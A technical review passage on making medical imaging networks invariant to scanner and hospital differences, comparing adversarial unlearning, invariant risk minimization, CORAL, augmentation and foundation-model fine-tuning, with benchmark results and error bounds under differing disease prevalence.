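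The method also worked with a larger number of small sites. Dinsdale and colleagues tested it on the autism collection ABIDE, using 16 scanners from three manufacturers, with between 27 and 165 training scans per scanner. Unlearning reduced the accuracy of predicting the scanner from 55.9% to 6.42%, close to the chance level of 6.25%. The error in predicted age fell at every site except one, where the participants were much older than elsewhere. The test scans came from the same 16 sites, so this experiment does not show how well the network would perform at a new one.

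### When the scanner is linked to the answer

If one scanner mostly imaged young people and another mostly old people, removing all information about the scanner would also remove information about age. Dinsdale and colleagues created this problem by selecting people from UK Biobank and OASIS so that the two age ranges overlapped by only 5, 10 or 15 years. They then ran the two unlearning steps only on people in the overlap, while still training the age predictor on everyone. The errors below are listed for UK Biobank first, then OASIS.

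| Overlap | Ordinary training | Unlearning on everyone | Unlearning on the overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 16.5 / 15.5 | 6.11 / 4.44 | 5.49 / 4.37 |
| 10 years | 9.66 / 13.6 | 4.20 / 4.29 | 3.93 / 4.04 |
| 15 years | 8.91 / 10.4 | 3.82 / 4.39 | 3.75 / 3.99 |

Using only the overlap was better every time, by 0.07 to 0.62 years. It also brought scanner accuracy closer to chance (50% to 53%, compared with 56% to 58%). Both versions were far better than ordinary training, but some of that gap may come from the per-dataset loss, which this experiment did not test on its own.

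The same idea could apply to a diagnosis. Dinsdale and colleagues suggest using only healthy volunteers to unlearn the scanner when one scanner imaged most of the patients. This requires some healthy volunteers from each scanner. If patients and controls shared no scanners, as in the early COVID-19 collections, the developer would need extra images from each machine.

Choosing a suitable subset can also keep training stable. In another experiment, 80% of the younger people were women and 80% of the older people were men, and Dinsdale and colleagues trained the network to unlearn both sex and scanner. When they unlearned sex on everyone, the loss exploded after about five passes through the data, and accuracy at predicting the scanner stayed at 100%. When they instead used a subset in which sex was balanced across ages, accuracy fell to 52% for scanner and 54% for sex. The age errors were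 3.53 and 4.53 years, compared with 3.45 and 4.85 years from ordinary training.

### Scanner information that bypasses the bottleneck

A segmentation network labels every point of an image, for example as grey matter, white matter or fluid. The most common design, the U-Net, compresses the image step by step to a bottleneck and then expands it. Skip connections carry detail from the compressing half to the expanding half, so scanner information can reach the output without passing through the bottleneck.

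Dinsdale and colleagues attached the scanner classifier at different points in a U-Net trained on UK Biobank and OASIS. The Dice score measures the overlap between the predicted and reference regions, where 1 is a perfect match. The last column is the accuracy of a separate classifier that predicted the scanner from the features just before the output.

| Scanner classifier attached at | Dice, UK Biobank | Dice, OASIS | Scanner accuracy (chance 50%) |
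|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere (ordinary training) | 0.906 | 0.915 | 100% |
| Bottleneck | 0.871 | 0.882 | 100% |
| Final layer | 0.910 | 0.916 | 51% |
| Both | 0.903 | 0.912 | 55% |

Unlearning at the bottleneck made the segmentations worse and left the scanner perfectly identifiable. Unlearning at the final layer removed nearly all the scanner information but barely changed the Dice scores, so scanner differences had done little harm before unlearning. The benefit was larger when few or none of the OASIS scans had reference segmentations. Unlearning requires only the scanner label, so it could still use all the OASIS scans.

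### Making a pneumonia score independent of the X-ray view

The scanner classifier can take the main network's final output as input instead of its features. In *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs*, Janizek, Erion and DeGrave (2020) trained a second network to predict the view (front-to-back or back-to-front) from the final pneumonia score alone. They alternated between training this network on the whole dataset and updating the pneumonia classifier on a single batch to make the view predictions worse.

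The training images came from Stanford's CheXpert, where 3.9% of the back-to-front images had a pneumonia label, compared with 2.1% of the front-to-back images. This is the reverse of the usual pattern, so a classifier that learned it would probably make errors elsewhere. After ordinary training, the second network could predict the view from the pneumonia score fairly well, but it couldn't predict the patient's sex, which had almost no association with pneumonia in these data. After adversarial training, it couldn't predict the view either.

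Janizek and colleagues compared this method with three older ones: giving the classifier the view as an extra input, deleting images until both views had the same pneumonia rate, and sampling some images more often to get the same balance. The external test used MIMIC-CXR, a dataset from Boston.

| Method | AUC at Stanford | AUC on MIMIC-CXR |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.791 | 0.703 |
| Adversarial training | 0.747 | 0.739 |
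| View as an extra input | 0.793 | 0.715 |
| Deleting images | 0.684 | 0.689 |
| Sampling some images more often | 0.685 | 0.648 |

Adversarial training lost 0.044 at Stanford and gained 0.036 in Boston. Both changes were larger than the variation between repeated runs (a standard deviation of at most 0.016). Some loss at Stanford is expected, because the view helped predict the pneumonia label there. Deleting images did badly partly because it removed 77,117 of them, or 35% of the training data.

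After adversarial training, the network's last layer still separated the two views, but the direction that separated them was almost at right angles to the direction that separated healthy from abnormal images (the correlation fell from 0.197 to 0.008). The network therefore hardly used the view in its pneumonia score.

In *Learning Invariant Feature Representation to Improve Generalization across Chest X-ray Datasets* (2020), Ghimire, Kashyap and colleagues used gradient reversal to remove information about which collection an image came from. They trained on three of four collections and tested on the fourth. The AUC on the unseen collection rose from 0.65 to 0.70 for Stanford, from 0.73 to 0.76 for the NIH and from 0.67 to 0.70 for Deccan Hospital in India. It stayed at 0.64 for MIMIC-CXR. The Deccan figure is weak evidence, because that test set had only 12 positive images. The gain on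 the NIH collection came with a drop in AUC from 0.82 to 0.71 on new images from the three training collections.

Ghimire and colleagues also tried alternating between the two networks and found no significant difference from gradient reversal. They had no trouble with stability, so gradient reversal does not always cause the instability that Dinsdale and colleagues saw.

### Limiting the information instead

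Moyer, Ver Steeg and colleagues (2019), in *Scanner Invariant Representations for Diffusion MRI Harmonization*, relied mainly on limiting how much information the network's code can hold. The network compresses part of a scan into this code, and a decoder reconstructs the image from the code and the site label. Because the decoder already has the site label, storing the site in the code would waste space. To harmonize a scan, they give the decoder the label of a different site.

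The site affects the code only through the image, so the information that the code holds about the site is

I(z; s) = I(z; x) − I(z; x | s).

The first term on the right is all the information the code holds about the image. The second is the part that would still be new to someone who knew the site. If a code holds 10 bits about the image and 9 would still be new, it holds 1 bit about the site, half of what is needed to identify one of four equally common sites. Training makes the first term small by compressing the code and keeps the second large by requiring a good reconstruction. Moyer and colleagues cannot calculate these terms exactly, so they minimize an upper bound, which makes the method "variational".

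They tested it on diffusion MRI, which measures how water moves through tissue. Fifteen people had been scanned on two machines with two protocols each, giving four "sites". The harmonized images were closer to the real scans from the target site than an earlier method's were. But newly trained classifiers could often still identify the site from the code. Their accuracy was 61%, 50% and 63% for three pairs of sites, where chance is 50%, and 41% for all four sites, where chance is 25%.

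Removing the term that specifically targets site information hardly changed these results (63%, 51%, 68% and 41%). Removing the general compression term as well raised the accuracy to 85% for one pair and 62% for all four sites. General compression therefore seems to have removed most of the site information. It can also remove other information, since compressing every scan to the same blank image would remove everything. The method also processed the scans in tiny patches, each consisting of one point and its six neighbours, so it could not remove scanner effects that extend across the brain.

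### Weak classifiers, loss weights and new scanners

A scanner classifier can fail because the information is gone or because the classifier is too simple to find it. Suppose a feature is always 0 for scanner A, and either −1 or +1, equally often, for scanner B. A classifier whose predicted probability can only rise or only fall as the feature increases will end up predicting 50% for every image, which gives the lowest possible confusion loss. But the feature's absolute value identifies the scanner perfectly, and a task predictor with more layers could use it. The theoretical guarantee in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* therefore requires the scanner classifier to be able to represent every rule that the task predictor can.

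The weight λ is difficult to choose because adversarial training can reduce performance at one site and improve it at another. In Janizek and colleagues' study, it did worse than ordinary training at Stanford but better in Boston. A developer who tuned λ on images from Stanford alone would probably have set it close to zero. Janizek and colleagues used λ = 1 throughout. Dinsdale and colleagues report that their results hardly depended on the loss weights, perhaps because age and scanner were only weakly related in their main experiment.

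New scanners are a problem because the scanner classifier can only find differences between the scanners it trains on. If a new machine blurs images in a way the others don't, the feature extractor won't have learned to ignore the blur. *PANDA* (2026), a paper on detecting Alzheimer's disease across scanners, argues that adversarial adaptation needs scans from the target machine during training. That is true of the method's original use, which matched labelled images from one source to unlabelled images from another. But Janizek, Ghimire, Dinsdale and their colleagues all tested networks on unseen collections, with uneven gains.

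Unlabelled scans from the new hospital do not fully solve the problem. Tzeng and colleagues point out that making two sources look alike overall does not guarantee that the classes line up. The network could match sick patients at one hospital with healthy patients at the other. To prevent such mismatches, Tzeng and colleagues used a few labelled images from the new source.

### Have the early gains held?

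Recent studies confirm that adversarial training makes a nuisance factor harder to detect and often beats ordinary training, but it no longer looks like the best method. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) compared gradient reversal with several alternatives on two tasks. One was to detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays, with the patient's sex as the shortcut. The other was to detect drusen, which are deposits under the retina, with an artificial noise pattern as the shortcut. The shortcut agreed with the diagnosis for 95% of training images and disagreed for 95% of images in the hardest test.

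Rebalancing means sampling the rare combinations of shortcut and diagnosis more often. Distance correlation measures dependence, and Müller and Berens used it to keep the features for the diagnosis separate from those for the shortcut. "Shortcut accuracy" is how accurately a nearest-neighbour classifier could predict the shortcut from the diagnostic features, where chance is 50%.

| Method | Lung fluid, AUC | Shortcut accuracy | Drusen, AUC | Shortcut accuracy |
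|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.46 | 85% | 0.74 | 84% |
| Gradient reversal | 0.64 | 69% | 0.93 | 76% |
| Rebalancing | 0.84 | 67% | 0.90 | 80% |
| Gradient reversal and rebalancing | 0.72 | 61% | 0.92 | 65% |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 0.85 | 54% | 0.98 | 55% |

For lung fluid, rebalancing alone did much better than gradient reversal, and combining the two did worse than rebalancing alone. For drusen, the two methods were too close to separate, given the variation between runs. Neither shortcut was a real scanner, so the ranking may differ for scanner signatures. The ranking also conflicts with the results of Janizek and colleagues, whose version of rebalancing did worse than ordinary training.

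In pathology, developers now apply the method to foundation models. Zhang (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Hospital Domain Bias in Pathology Foundation Models*, leaves the foundation model unchanged and trains a small add-on network with gradient reversal to remove information about the hospital from its features. This made the hospital much harder to predict, while disease classification stayed the same or improved. *Adaptive Learning Strategies for Mitotic Figure Classification in MIDOG2025 Challenge* (2025) describes a competition entry that used gradient reversal with scanner labels to recognize dividing cells. The entry also averaged its predictions over rotated, flipped and recoloured copies of each image, so we can't tell from its overall performance how much the scanner classifier contributed.

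Fine-tuning the foundation model is a strong alternative to adversarial unlearning. Filiot and colleagues fine-tuned ten models, which raised the average robustness index from 0.72 to 0.87 and improved every model's overall performance on other pathology tasks. Phikon-v2's features for lymph-node tiles from five medical centres had clustered by centre, but after fine-tuning they clustered by whether the tile contained cancer (an agreement of 0.67, compared with 0.01 for the centre), even though none of the five centres had contributed to the fine-tuning. They compared each model with its original version, not with an adversarially trained one, so a direct comparison on unseen hospitals is still needed.

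## Do other invariance methods beat ordinary training on unseen hospitals?

In the X-ray tests by Ghimire and colleagues, adversarial training raised the AUC on an unseen collection by at most 0.05. Other methods treat each hospital as an environment and change the training loss to penalize a model for behaving differently from one hospital to the next. In the main test of these methods on chest X-rays, none consistently beat ordinary training.

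### Four objectives

Below, R_e is the model's average loss at hospital e, and λ sets the weight of a penalty.

Invariant risk minimization (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues introduced, splits the model into a feature extractor Φ and a final classifier w. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the objective as

minimize Σ_e R_e(w∘Φ), subject to w minimizing R_e(w̄∘Φ) over all classifiers w̄, for every hospital e.

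One final classifier must be the best possible at every hospital, given the features. If a feature means pneumonia at one hospital and health at another, no single classifier can be best at both, so the extractor has to drop it. This constraint is hard to optimize directly. The practical version, which *eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)* (2026) describes, fixes the final classifier at 1 and adds a penalty if a hospital would gain from scaling all the scores up or down:

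minimize Σ_e R_e(Φ) + λ Σ_e (slope of R_e(w·Φ) at w = 1)².

Risk extrapolation (VREx) requires similar losses at all hospitals:

minimize Σ_e R_e + λ Var(R_e).

Worst-group training (GroupDRO) works on whichever hospital currently has the highest loss:

minimize max_e R_e.

CORAL compares features instead of losses. If μ is the average of each feature at a hospital and C is the covariance matrix, which records how the features vary together, the objective for hospitals A and B is

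minimize R_A + R_B + λ(‖μ_A − μ_B‖² + ‖C_A − C_B‖²).

Vanchhay and colleagues applied the same idea to finished features, whereas here it shapes the features during training.

The invented hospitals with round and square side markers show how the objectives work. Pooling the images gave a marker rule that assigns 82% probability to its answer and an opacity rule that assigns 70%. The loss is −log of the probability assigned to the correct diagnosis.

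| | Marker rule | Opacity rule |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled loss (ordinary training) | 0.47 | 0.61 |
| Loss at hospital A | 0.35 | 0.61 |
| Loss at hospital B | 1.56 | 0.61 |
| IRM penalty | 1.21 | 0 |
| VREx penalty (variance of the losses) | 0.37 | 0 |
| GroupDRO objective (worst loss) | 1.56 | 0.61 |

Ordinary training prefers the marker and the other objectives prefer the opacity. For the IRM penalty, the marker rule's score is ±1.52, the log odds of 82%. At A the marker is right 90% of the time, so the slope is 1.52 × (0.82 − 0.90) = −0.12. At B it is right 10% of the time, so the slope is 1.52 × (0.82 − 0.10) = 1.09. The squares add up to 1.21. (Merely counting the two hospitals equally would also favour the opacity here, because the marker rule's losses add up to 1.91 and the opacity rule's to 1.22.)

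Equal losses are not always desirable. Suppose a model's loss is 0.30 at hospital A and 0.50 at hospital B because B's images are noisier. The average is 0.40 and the variance is 0.01. If the VREx objective is the average loss plus λ times the variance, and λ is 20, this model's objective is 0.60. A model with a loss of 0.50 at both hospitals has a lower objective, 0.50, although it is worse for A's patients and no better for B's.

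### Eight methods on four X-ray collections

The main test is the 2021 benchmark of clinical domain generalization by Zhang and colleagues, who compared ordinary training, the four methods above and three others. RVP is like VREx but penalizes the standard deviation of the losses. IGA penalizes differences between the hospitals' gradients. MLDG repeatedly treats one training hospital as if it were new.

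Each of four public chest X-ray collections counted as one hospital. The networks trained on MIMIC-CXR from Boston (249,995 images) and CheXpert from Stanford (191,229), and the test images came from PadChest in Spain (99,934). The two tasks were predicting eight findings and predicting pneumonia alone. All methods used the same pretrained network and the same random flips, rotations and crops.

For each method, Zhang and colleagues tried ten random settings, kept the best model, and repeated the search five times. They chose the best model in two ways: by its AUC on reserved images from the two training hospitals, or by its AUC on the NIH collection, which they used for nothing else. They also trained two reference models, one on PadChest alone and one on all the collections, including PadChest. The table gives the average AUC on PadChest.

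| Method | Eight findings, chosen on training hospitals | Eight findings, chosen on NIH | Pneumonia, chosen on training hospitals | Pneumonia, chosen on NIH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.862 | 0.845 | 0.718 | 0.697 |
| GroupDRO | 0.856 | 0.860 | 0.725 | 0.730 |
| IRM | 0.857 | 0.846 | 0.711 | 0.693 |
| VREx | 0.846 | 0.844 | 0.719 | 0.712 |
| RVP | 0.847 | 0.838 | 0.727 | 0.725 |
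| IGA | 0.794 | 0.780 | 0.639 | 0.643 |
| CORAL | 0.855 | 0.850 | 0.756 | 0.735 |
| MLDG | 0.803 | 0.805 | 0.600 | 0.578 |
| Reference: PadChest only | 0.894 | 0.894 | 0.841 | 0.841 |
| Reference: all collections | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.812 | 0.812 |

GroupDRO and CORAL each beat ordinary training in three of the four columns, but most of their gains were within the variation between searches. CORAL's largest gain was 0.038, for pneumonia, compared with a standard deviation of 0.053 for ordinary training. That gain closed less than a third of the gap between ordinary training and the network trained on PadChest alone. IGA and MLDG did worse than ordinary training in every column.

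Some of the reference network's lead may come from shortcuts that work only in PadChest's own hospital. Still, Zhang and colleagues point out that a hospital with enough labelled images could train its own model, and that doing so beat the invariance methods in almost all their tests.

### Adding a shortcut on purpose

Zhang and colleagues also used intensive-care records from several US regions to predict which patients would die in hospital. An ordinarily trained model that had seen no data from the South reached an AUC of 0.879 there, about the same as a model that had (0.878). This left no gap for an invariance method to close, so they created one by adding a spurious feature to each record.

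The clue was a copy of the outcome with some values flipped. In the South, 90% of the values were flipped, so a model that relied on the clue would do very badly. In the data reserved for choosing a model, 50% were flipped. The table shows the AUC in the South as the clue becomes less reliable in the three training regions.

| Share of wrong copies in the training regions | Ordinary, chosen on training regions | Other seven methods | Ordinary, chosen on reserved data | Other seven methods |
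|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0%, 10%, 20% | 0.305 | 0.317–0.400 | 0.678 | 0.612–0.733 |
| 20%, 30%, 40% | 0.694 | 0.660–0.726 | 0.697 | 0.684–0.757 |
| 40%, 50%, 60% | 0.865 | 0.845–0.872 | 0.865 | 0.845–0.868 |

The invariance methods helped most when the clue was most reliable in training, but even then the best one scored far below the 0.879 that ordinary training achieved without the clue. Choosing the model on different data raised the AUC of ordinary training by 0.373, about four times the largest gain from changing the method in the same row.

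Zhang and colleagues tested the methods on X-rays with the patient's sex as the shortcut. They discarded images until 20% of men and 2% of women in MIMIC-CXR had pneumonia, compared with 10% and 3% in CheXpert and 5% of both in PadChest. When the model was chosen using data from the training hospitals, ordinary training had an AUC of 0.640 on PadChest. CORAL was the best of the other methods, at 0.653, and IRM had an AUC of 0.605. A network trained on PadChest alone reached 0.840.

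In the intensive-care records, adding each patient's sex to the model's inputs made this kind of shortcut more harmful. The AUC of ordinary training fell from 0.766 to 0.652, and no invariance method did noticeably better.

### Why the methods may fail

Two training hospitals may be too few, or too alike, to expose a shortcut. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* states IRM's guarantee only for sufficiently diverse environments, and Zhang and colleagues cite earlier theory that IRM fails unless the training environments cover the range of possible ones. Nobody knows how many hospitals would be enough for chest X-rays.

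An experiment by Zhang and colleagues supports the point about diversity. They added noise to patients' recorded weight so that it predicted death in the training regions and survival in the South. When they doubled the differences between the training regions, ordinary training improved from 0.388 to 0.556 and RVP from 0.418 to 0.655. More varied data therefore helped every model and widened RVP's advantage.

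The penalties may also be too weak for a large network, because it can memorize its training images. If it gives the correct answer a probability of 99.99% for every image at both hospitals, all the losses are almost zero, and so are their variance and the worst loss. The IRM penalty is also below one millionth per hospital, even if the network uses a different shortcut at each one. *Malign Overfitting* (2022) cites proofs that the practical IRM penalty can't distinguish between solutions with zero training loss. CORAL's penalty depends on the features, so it doesn't vanish just because the losses do. This might help explain CORAL's good results for pneumonia.

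This objection is sound in theory, but it's unclear how much it mattered for the X-rays, where noisy labels and choosing the best model on held-out images should limit memorization. In the unaltered intensive-care data, where the South hardly differed from the other regions, raising the penalty weight λ made performance worse, so a developer can't count on a larger λ to fix a weak penalty.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the methods did better with added shortcuts partly because the artificial clue was a single variable, whereas real hospitals differ in many ways at once. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) offers indirect support, since the drop in performance on another X-ray collection depended more on the pair of collections than on the network. The models usually kept their sensitivity but raised more false alarms, so their cut-offs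 no longer suited the new hospital. A method that aligns features might not fix that problem, and the AUC would not show it. But the number of differences between hospitals can't be the whole explanation, because the sex shortcut was also a single variable and the methods still failed to overcome it.

The evidence on model selection is mixed. The first row of the intensive-care table shows how much worse a model can perform when it is chosen on data from familiar sites. Zhang and colleagues also cite a study of coloured digits in which most of the invariance methods' gains disappeared once researchers stopped using the test environment to choose the model. But with the real X-rays, choosing the model on the NIH collection lowered the AUC of ordinary training on both tasks. Choosing a model on data from a separate hospital probably helps only if that hospital resembles the one where the model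 will be used.

Diaz, Golland and colleagues (2026) give another reason in *Why Invariance is Not Enough for Biomedical Domain Generalization*: features that vary between hospitals can still contain useful information. They prove that, under their assumptions, a model restricted to stable features does worse in any one environment than the best model that also uses the unstable ones. In their experiments, training on stable features alone was no better than training on the original images with extensive augmentation (random changes to the training images).

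### More varied images

Augmentation is the obvious alternative to these methods because it needs no hospital labels. Diaz and colleagues compared ordinary training with a range of other methods on outlining the prostate in MRI scans from a different site. Ordinary training had a Dice score of 0.830. Six of the other methods, including four forms of augmentation, scored between 0.821 and 0.841, with standard errors of 0.006 to 0.008. Some of these six helped much more when the test images came from another type of scanner altogether. On one abdominal dataset, a form of augmentation raised the score from 0.574 to 0.665. The change of site may have been too mild for these methods to show much benefit.

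Tissue slides benefit more, because their colours often differ between hospitals. *Domain Generalization in Computational Pathology* (2023) tested models on each group of slides in turn and found that carefully designed ordinary training did well when the data were varied and well labelled. Randomly changing the stain colours improved the results considerably.

Camelyon17 is a benchmark of lymph-node slides from five hospitals. According to Zhang and colleagues, an earlier study found that IRM and CORAL were more than ten percentage points less accurate on it than ordinary training. In *Shortcut Invariance*, Pal, Varshney and Rai (2025) trained on three of the hospitals and added noise to the features most correlated with the diagnosis. Their accuracy at the other two was 83.3%, compared with 81.6% for ordinary training, but results varied by 2.1 points between runs. *MorphGen* (2025) trained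 on one centre at a time, and augmentation raised the average score of ordinary training from 62.4 to 85.5. Generalising from one centre is harder than from three, which leaves more room for improvement.

*Semantic Data Augmentation Enhanced Invariant Risk Minimization for Medical Image Domain Generalization* (2025) reports that IRM and VREx significantly outperformed ordinary training on retinal images. However, *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (2025) describes IRM as poor at generalizing to new environments, both in theory and in experiments. Results seem to depend heavily on the dataset, so a developer can't assume that a gain on retinal images will carry over to X-rays.

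### Separating the features

The February 2026 benchmark by Müller and Berens tested a different approach, feature disentanglement. Their networks compressed each image to four numbers, two for the diagnosis and two for the shortcut, while a penalty discouraged any dependence between the pairs. Distance correlation was the dependence measure that worked best with rebalancing. Without rebalancing, it raised the AUC for detecting lung fluid in the hardest test only to 0.49, from 0.46 with ordinary training.

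Mutual information, another measure of dependence, worked without rebalancing. It reached 0.85 for lung fluid and 0.97 for drusen, about the same as distance correlation with rebalancing. But training took 52 and 76 minutes on one graphics card, compared with 3 and 10 minutes for distance correlation. Ordinary training took 6 and 5 minutes, and rebalancing alone took 2 and 6. Training time is therefore a reason to prefer distance correlation, but hardly a reason to avoid disentanglement.

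The benefits depended on how strong the shortcut was. For drusen, they appeared only when the shortcut agreed with the diagnosis in about 90% or more of the training images. For lung fluid, several methods already helped at 70% to 85% agreement. The benchmark included no unseen hospital, so it doesn't show whether disentanglement would help at one.

### The same slide on several scanners

Like travelling subjects in brain imaging, scans of the same slide on several machines separate the effects of the equipment from differences between patients. *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* uses such scans in a loss called ScanGen. It leaves the foundation model unchanged and trains a small network on top of it to minimize

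(1 − α) d(same tissue, different scanners)² + α max(0, r − d(different tissue, same scanner))²,

where d is the distance between two sets of features. The first term pulls scans of the same tissue together. The second pushes different tissues apart until they are a distance r from each other, which stops the network from giving every slide the same features. With α = 0.2 and r = 1, suppose the two distances are 0.5 and 0.2, so that the features group slides by scanner. The loss is 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.33. If training changes the distances to 0.1 and 0.8, it falls to 0.02.

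The task was to predict an *EGFR* mutation in lung cancer. The classifier was trained on 1,144 public slides, and ScanGen on 54 other specimens, each imaged on six scanners. The test used another 224 specimens imaged on the same six scanners. "Scanner variation" is the standard deviation of a specimen's scores across scanners, divided by the absolute value of their mean.

| Foundation model | AUC without ScanGen | AUC with ScanGen | Scanner variation without | Scanner variation with |
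|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon | 0.738 | 0.768 | 0.389 | 0.121 |
| UNI | 0.733 | 0.744 | 0.401 | 0.318 |
| Virchow | 0.744 | 0.758 | 0.443 | 0.206 |
| Prov-GigaPath | 0.736 | 0.770 | 0.450 | 0.414 |
| H-Optimus-0 | 0.821 | 0.835 | 0.324 | 0.215 |

Scanner variation fell by between 8% and 69%, and the AUC rose slightly for every model. The AUC matters because a classifier that gave every slide the same score would have no scanner variation but would be useless. Some of the benefit may come from the extra 54 specimens, since they belonged to the same collection as the test slides and the comparison models did not train on them. The variation measure can also mislead because it falls if all the scores move further from zero, even when the gaps between scanners stay the same.

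ScanGen's benefit depended on the number and choice of scanners used in training. Training on three of the six scanners reduced variation across all six by 27%, and the benefit levelled off at five. The least useful combinations most often included two similar Leica machines. These results fit the argument that an invariance method needs varied environments, and they give some evidence that ScanGen can help with an unseen scanner. Most of the extra work is in rescanning slides, because the added network has only three layers.

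### Fine-tuning the foundation model

In July 2026, Filiot and colleagues fine-tuned the foundation models themselves, without using diagnostic labels. This raised the average robustness index. It also improved the average score of all ten models on 63 slide-level tasks, such as predicting mutations and survival, from 54.9 to 56.6. Nine of the ten also got better at predicting gene activity from tissue, with the average correlation rising from 0.398 to 0.411. These gains are modest, but they suggest that removing scanner information does not have to remove biological information too.

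To find where in the network fine-tuning changed H-Optimus-0, Filiot and colleagues matched tissue patches across five scanners using features from different layers. The fine-tuned version reached a given level of accuracy about eight layers earlier than the original, and its final matching score was about 0.99, compared with 0.91. The researchers conclude that correcting only the final features can reduce scanner differences but can't remove them entirely.

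*Do Center Biases Propagate?* (2026) supports changing the model. It found that centre information in the features can carry through to whole-slide predictions. Correcting the features with ComBat lowered the paper's combined measure of performance and robustness in 34 of 48 comparisons.

Fine-tuning did not bring every model up to the break-even point of 0.5. Phikon's index on the lymph-node dataset rose only from 0.01 to 0.24. Filiot and colleagues describe fine-tuning as lightweight, although they ran it on a European supercomputer. They also acknowledge that the index doesn't directly measure how well a particular diagnostic or survival model will work on slides from another laboratory.

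## What happens when disease is more common at some sites than at others?

When a disease is more common at one hospital than at another, a network can improve its predictions by learning the site signature. The difference in prevalence also makes the signature harder to remove, because features that contain no information about the hospital can't perfectly predict the disease.

### When site and diagnosis coincide

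The early COVID-19 collections were the extreme case, with every positive image from one source and every negative image from another. Suppose the positive images are slightly grainier. The grain could come from infected lungs or from the machines, and both explanations fit the images equally well. More images from the same two sources wouldn't help. DeGrave and colleagues point out that training the network to ignore the source wouldn't help either, because its features would then no longer distinguish positive from negative images.

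No method can separate source from disease using these data alone. The developer needs something extra, such as images of healthy patients from the first source, or a sound medical reason to believe that COVID-19 doesn't make images grainy.

### The smallest possible error

The problem is milder when both hospitals have some patients with the disease, but it doesn't disappear. Let π_A and π_B be the prevalences at hospitals A and B. If the features have the same distribution at both hospitals, a classifier that applies one rule to them will call the same share of patients sick at each. Call this share q. At hospital A, q − π_A equals the false positives minus the false negatives, as shares of all patients. The error rate is their sum, so it can't be smaller than the size of that difference:

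error_A ≥ |q − π_A| and error_B ≥ |q − π_B|, so error_A + error_B ≥ |π_A − π_B|.

In the pneumonia study by Zech and colleagues, the prevalence was 34.2% at Mount Sinai and 1.2% at the NIH. A classifier whose predictions carried no information about the hospital would call the same share of patients sick at both, so its two error rates would add up to at least 33 percentage points. If that share were 10%, the error rate would be at least 24.2% at Mount Sinai and 8.8% at the NIH. Calling everyone healthy gives a total of 35.4 points, so such a classifier could improve on that rule by at most 2.4 points.

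The limit hardly matters when the difference in prevalence is small. Janizek and colleagues made a pneumonia score independent of the X-ray view. The pneumonia rates for the two views were 3.9% and 2.1%, so the minimum is 1.8 percentage points.

The limit applies to a single cut-off, not to the AUC within each hospital. A score could rank patients perfectly at both hospitals and still have the same distribution at each. Patients with the disease would then have the top 34.2% of scores at Mount Sinai and the top 1.2% at the NIH, so no single cut-off could separate them from the other patients at both hospitals.

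Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, proved a related limit that also covers features that hide the site only partly:

error_A + error_B ≥ ½(d_Y − d_Z)², if d_Y ≥ d_Z.

Here d_Y is the Jensen–Shannon distance between the two hospitals' mixes of diagnoses, and d_Z is the same distance between their feature distributions. Both run from 0 to 1. The predictions can't differ between hospitals by more than the features do, and at each hospital the distance between the predicted and true mix of diagnoses is at most the square root of the error rate. Adding up these distances gives d_Y ≤ d_Z + √error_A + √error_B, and the limit follows.

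For prevalences of 34.2% and 1.2% and identical features, this formula gives a minimum of about 8 points, so the direct argument is stronger here. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their limit is not the tightest possible. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) stresses that the limit holds for any algorithm, so replacing gradient reversal with a confusion loss would not avoid it.

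Matching distributions across sites can fail even when prevalence is equal. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, a measurement runs from −1 to 0 at hospital A, where the upper half of patients are sick, and from 1 to 2 at hospital B, where the lower half are. The rule "sick if between −0.5 and 1.5" classifies every patient correctly. Shifting both ranges onto 0 to 1 makes the distributions match exactly, but a value of 0.8 then means sick at A and healthy at B. Any rule based on the shifted value is wrong about each value at one of the hospitals, so the two hospitals' error rates add up to 100%.

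When gradient reversal was used to adapt digit classifiers to new collections with different digit frequencies, accuracy on the new collection rose for fewer than ten iterations and then slowly fell, while accuracy on the training collection kept rising. A developer who tracked accuracy only at the training hospitals would miss a decline like this.

### Matching patients with the same diagnosis

One way around the limit is to require the features to have the same distribution at both hospitals among sick patients and, separately, among healthy patients, rather than across all patients combined. For adversarial unlearning, this could mean training one scanner classifier on sick patients and another on healthy ones.

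Suppose a classifier detects 80% of pneumonia cases and correctly clears 90% of other patients at both hospitals. It satisfies the new requirement, but it calls 34% of patients sick at Mount Sinai and 11% at the NIH. Its error rates are 13.4% and 10.1%, a total of 23.5 points. This fairly ordinary classifier therefore has a lower total error than any classifier whose features hide the hospital completely.

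This approach needs sick and healthy patients from every site, but 53 of the 83 centres in the Parkinson's collection had only one or the other. It also assumes that patients with the same diagnosis are similar at each hospital. Most of Mount Sinai's images came from inpatients, whose pneumonia may well have been more severe than that of NIH patients. Forcing the two groups' features to match could remove real signs of severity.

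### Weighting the images

A second option is to weight the training images so that site and disease become unrelated. Each image gets the weight

w = p(diagnosis) / p(diagnosis | site).

In the combined data from the two hospitals, 10.3% of images have a pneumonia label. A pneumonia image from Mount Sinai therefore gets a weight of 0.103 / 0.342 = 0.30.

| Group | Images | Weight | Weighted total |
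|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai, pneumonia | 14,515 | 0.30 | 4,354 |
| Mount Sinai, no pneumonia | 27,881 | 1.36 | 38,042 |
| NIH, pneumonia | 1,353 | 8.51 | 11,514 |
| NIH, no pneumonia | 110,767 | 0.91 | 100,606 |

Weighting makes the prevalence 10.3% at both hospitals and reduces the minimum error to zero, but 1,353 NIH images then carry 73% of the weight of all pneumonia cases. By a standard formula for effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², the 15,868 pneumonia images are equivalent to only about 2,500 equally weighted ones.

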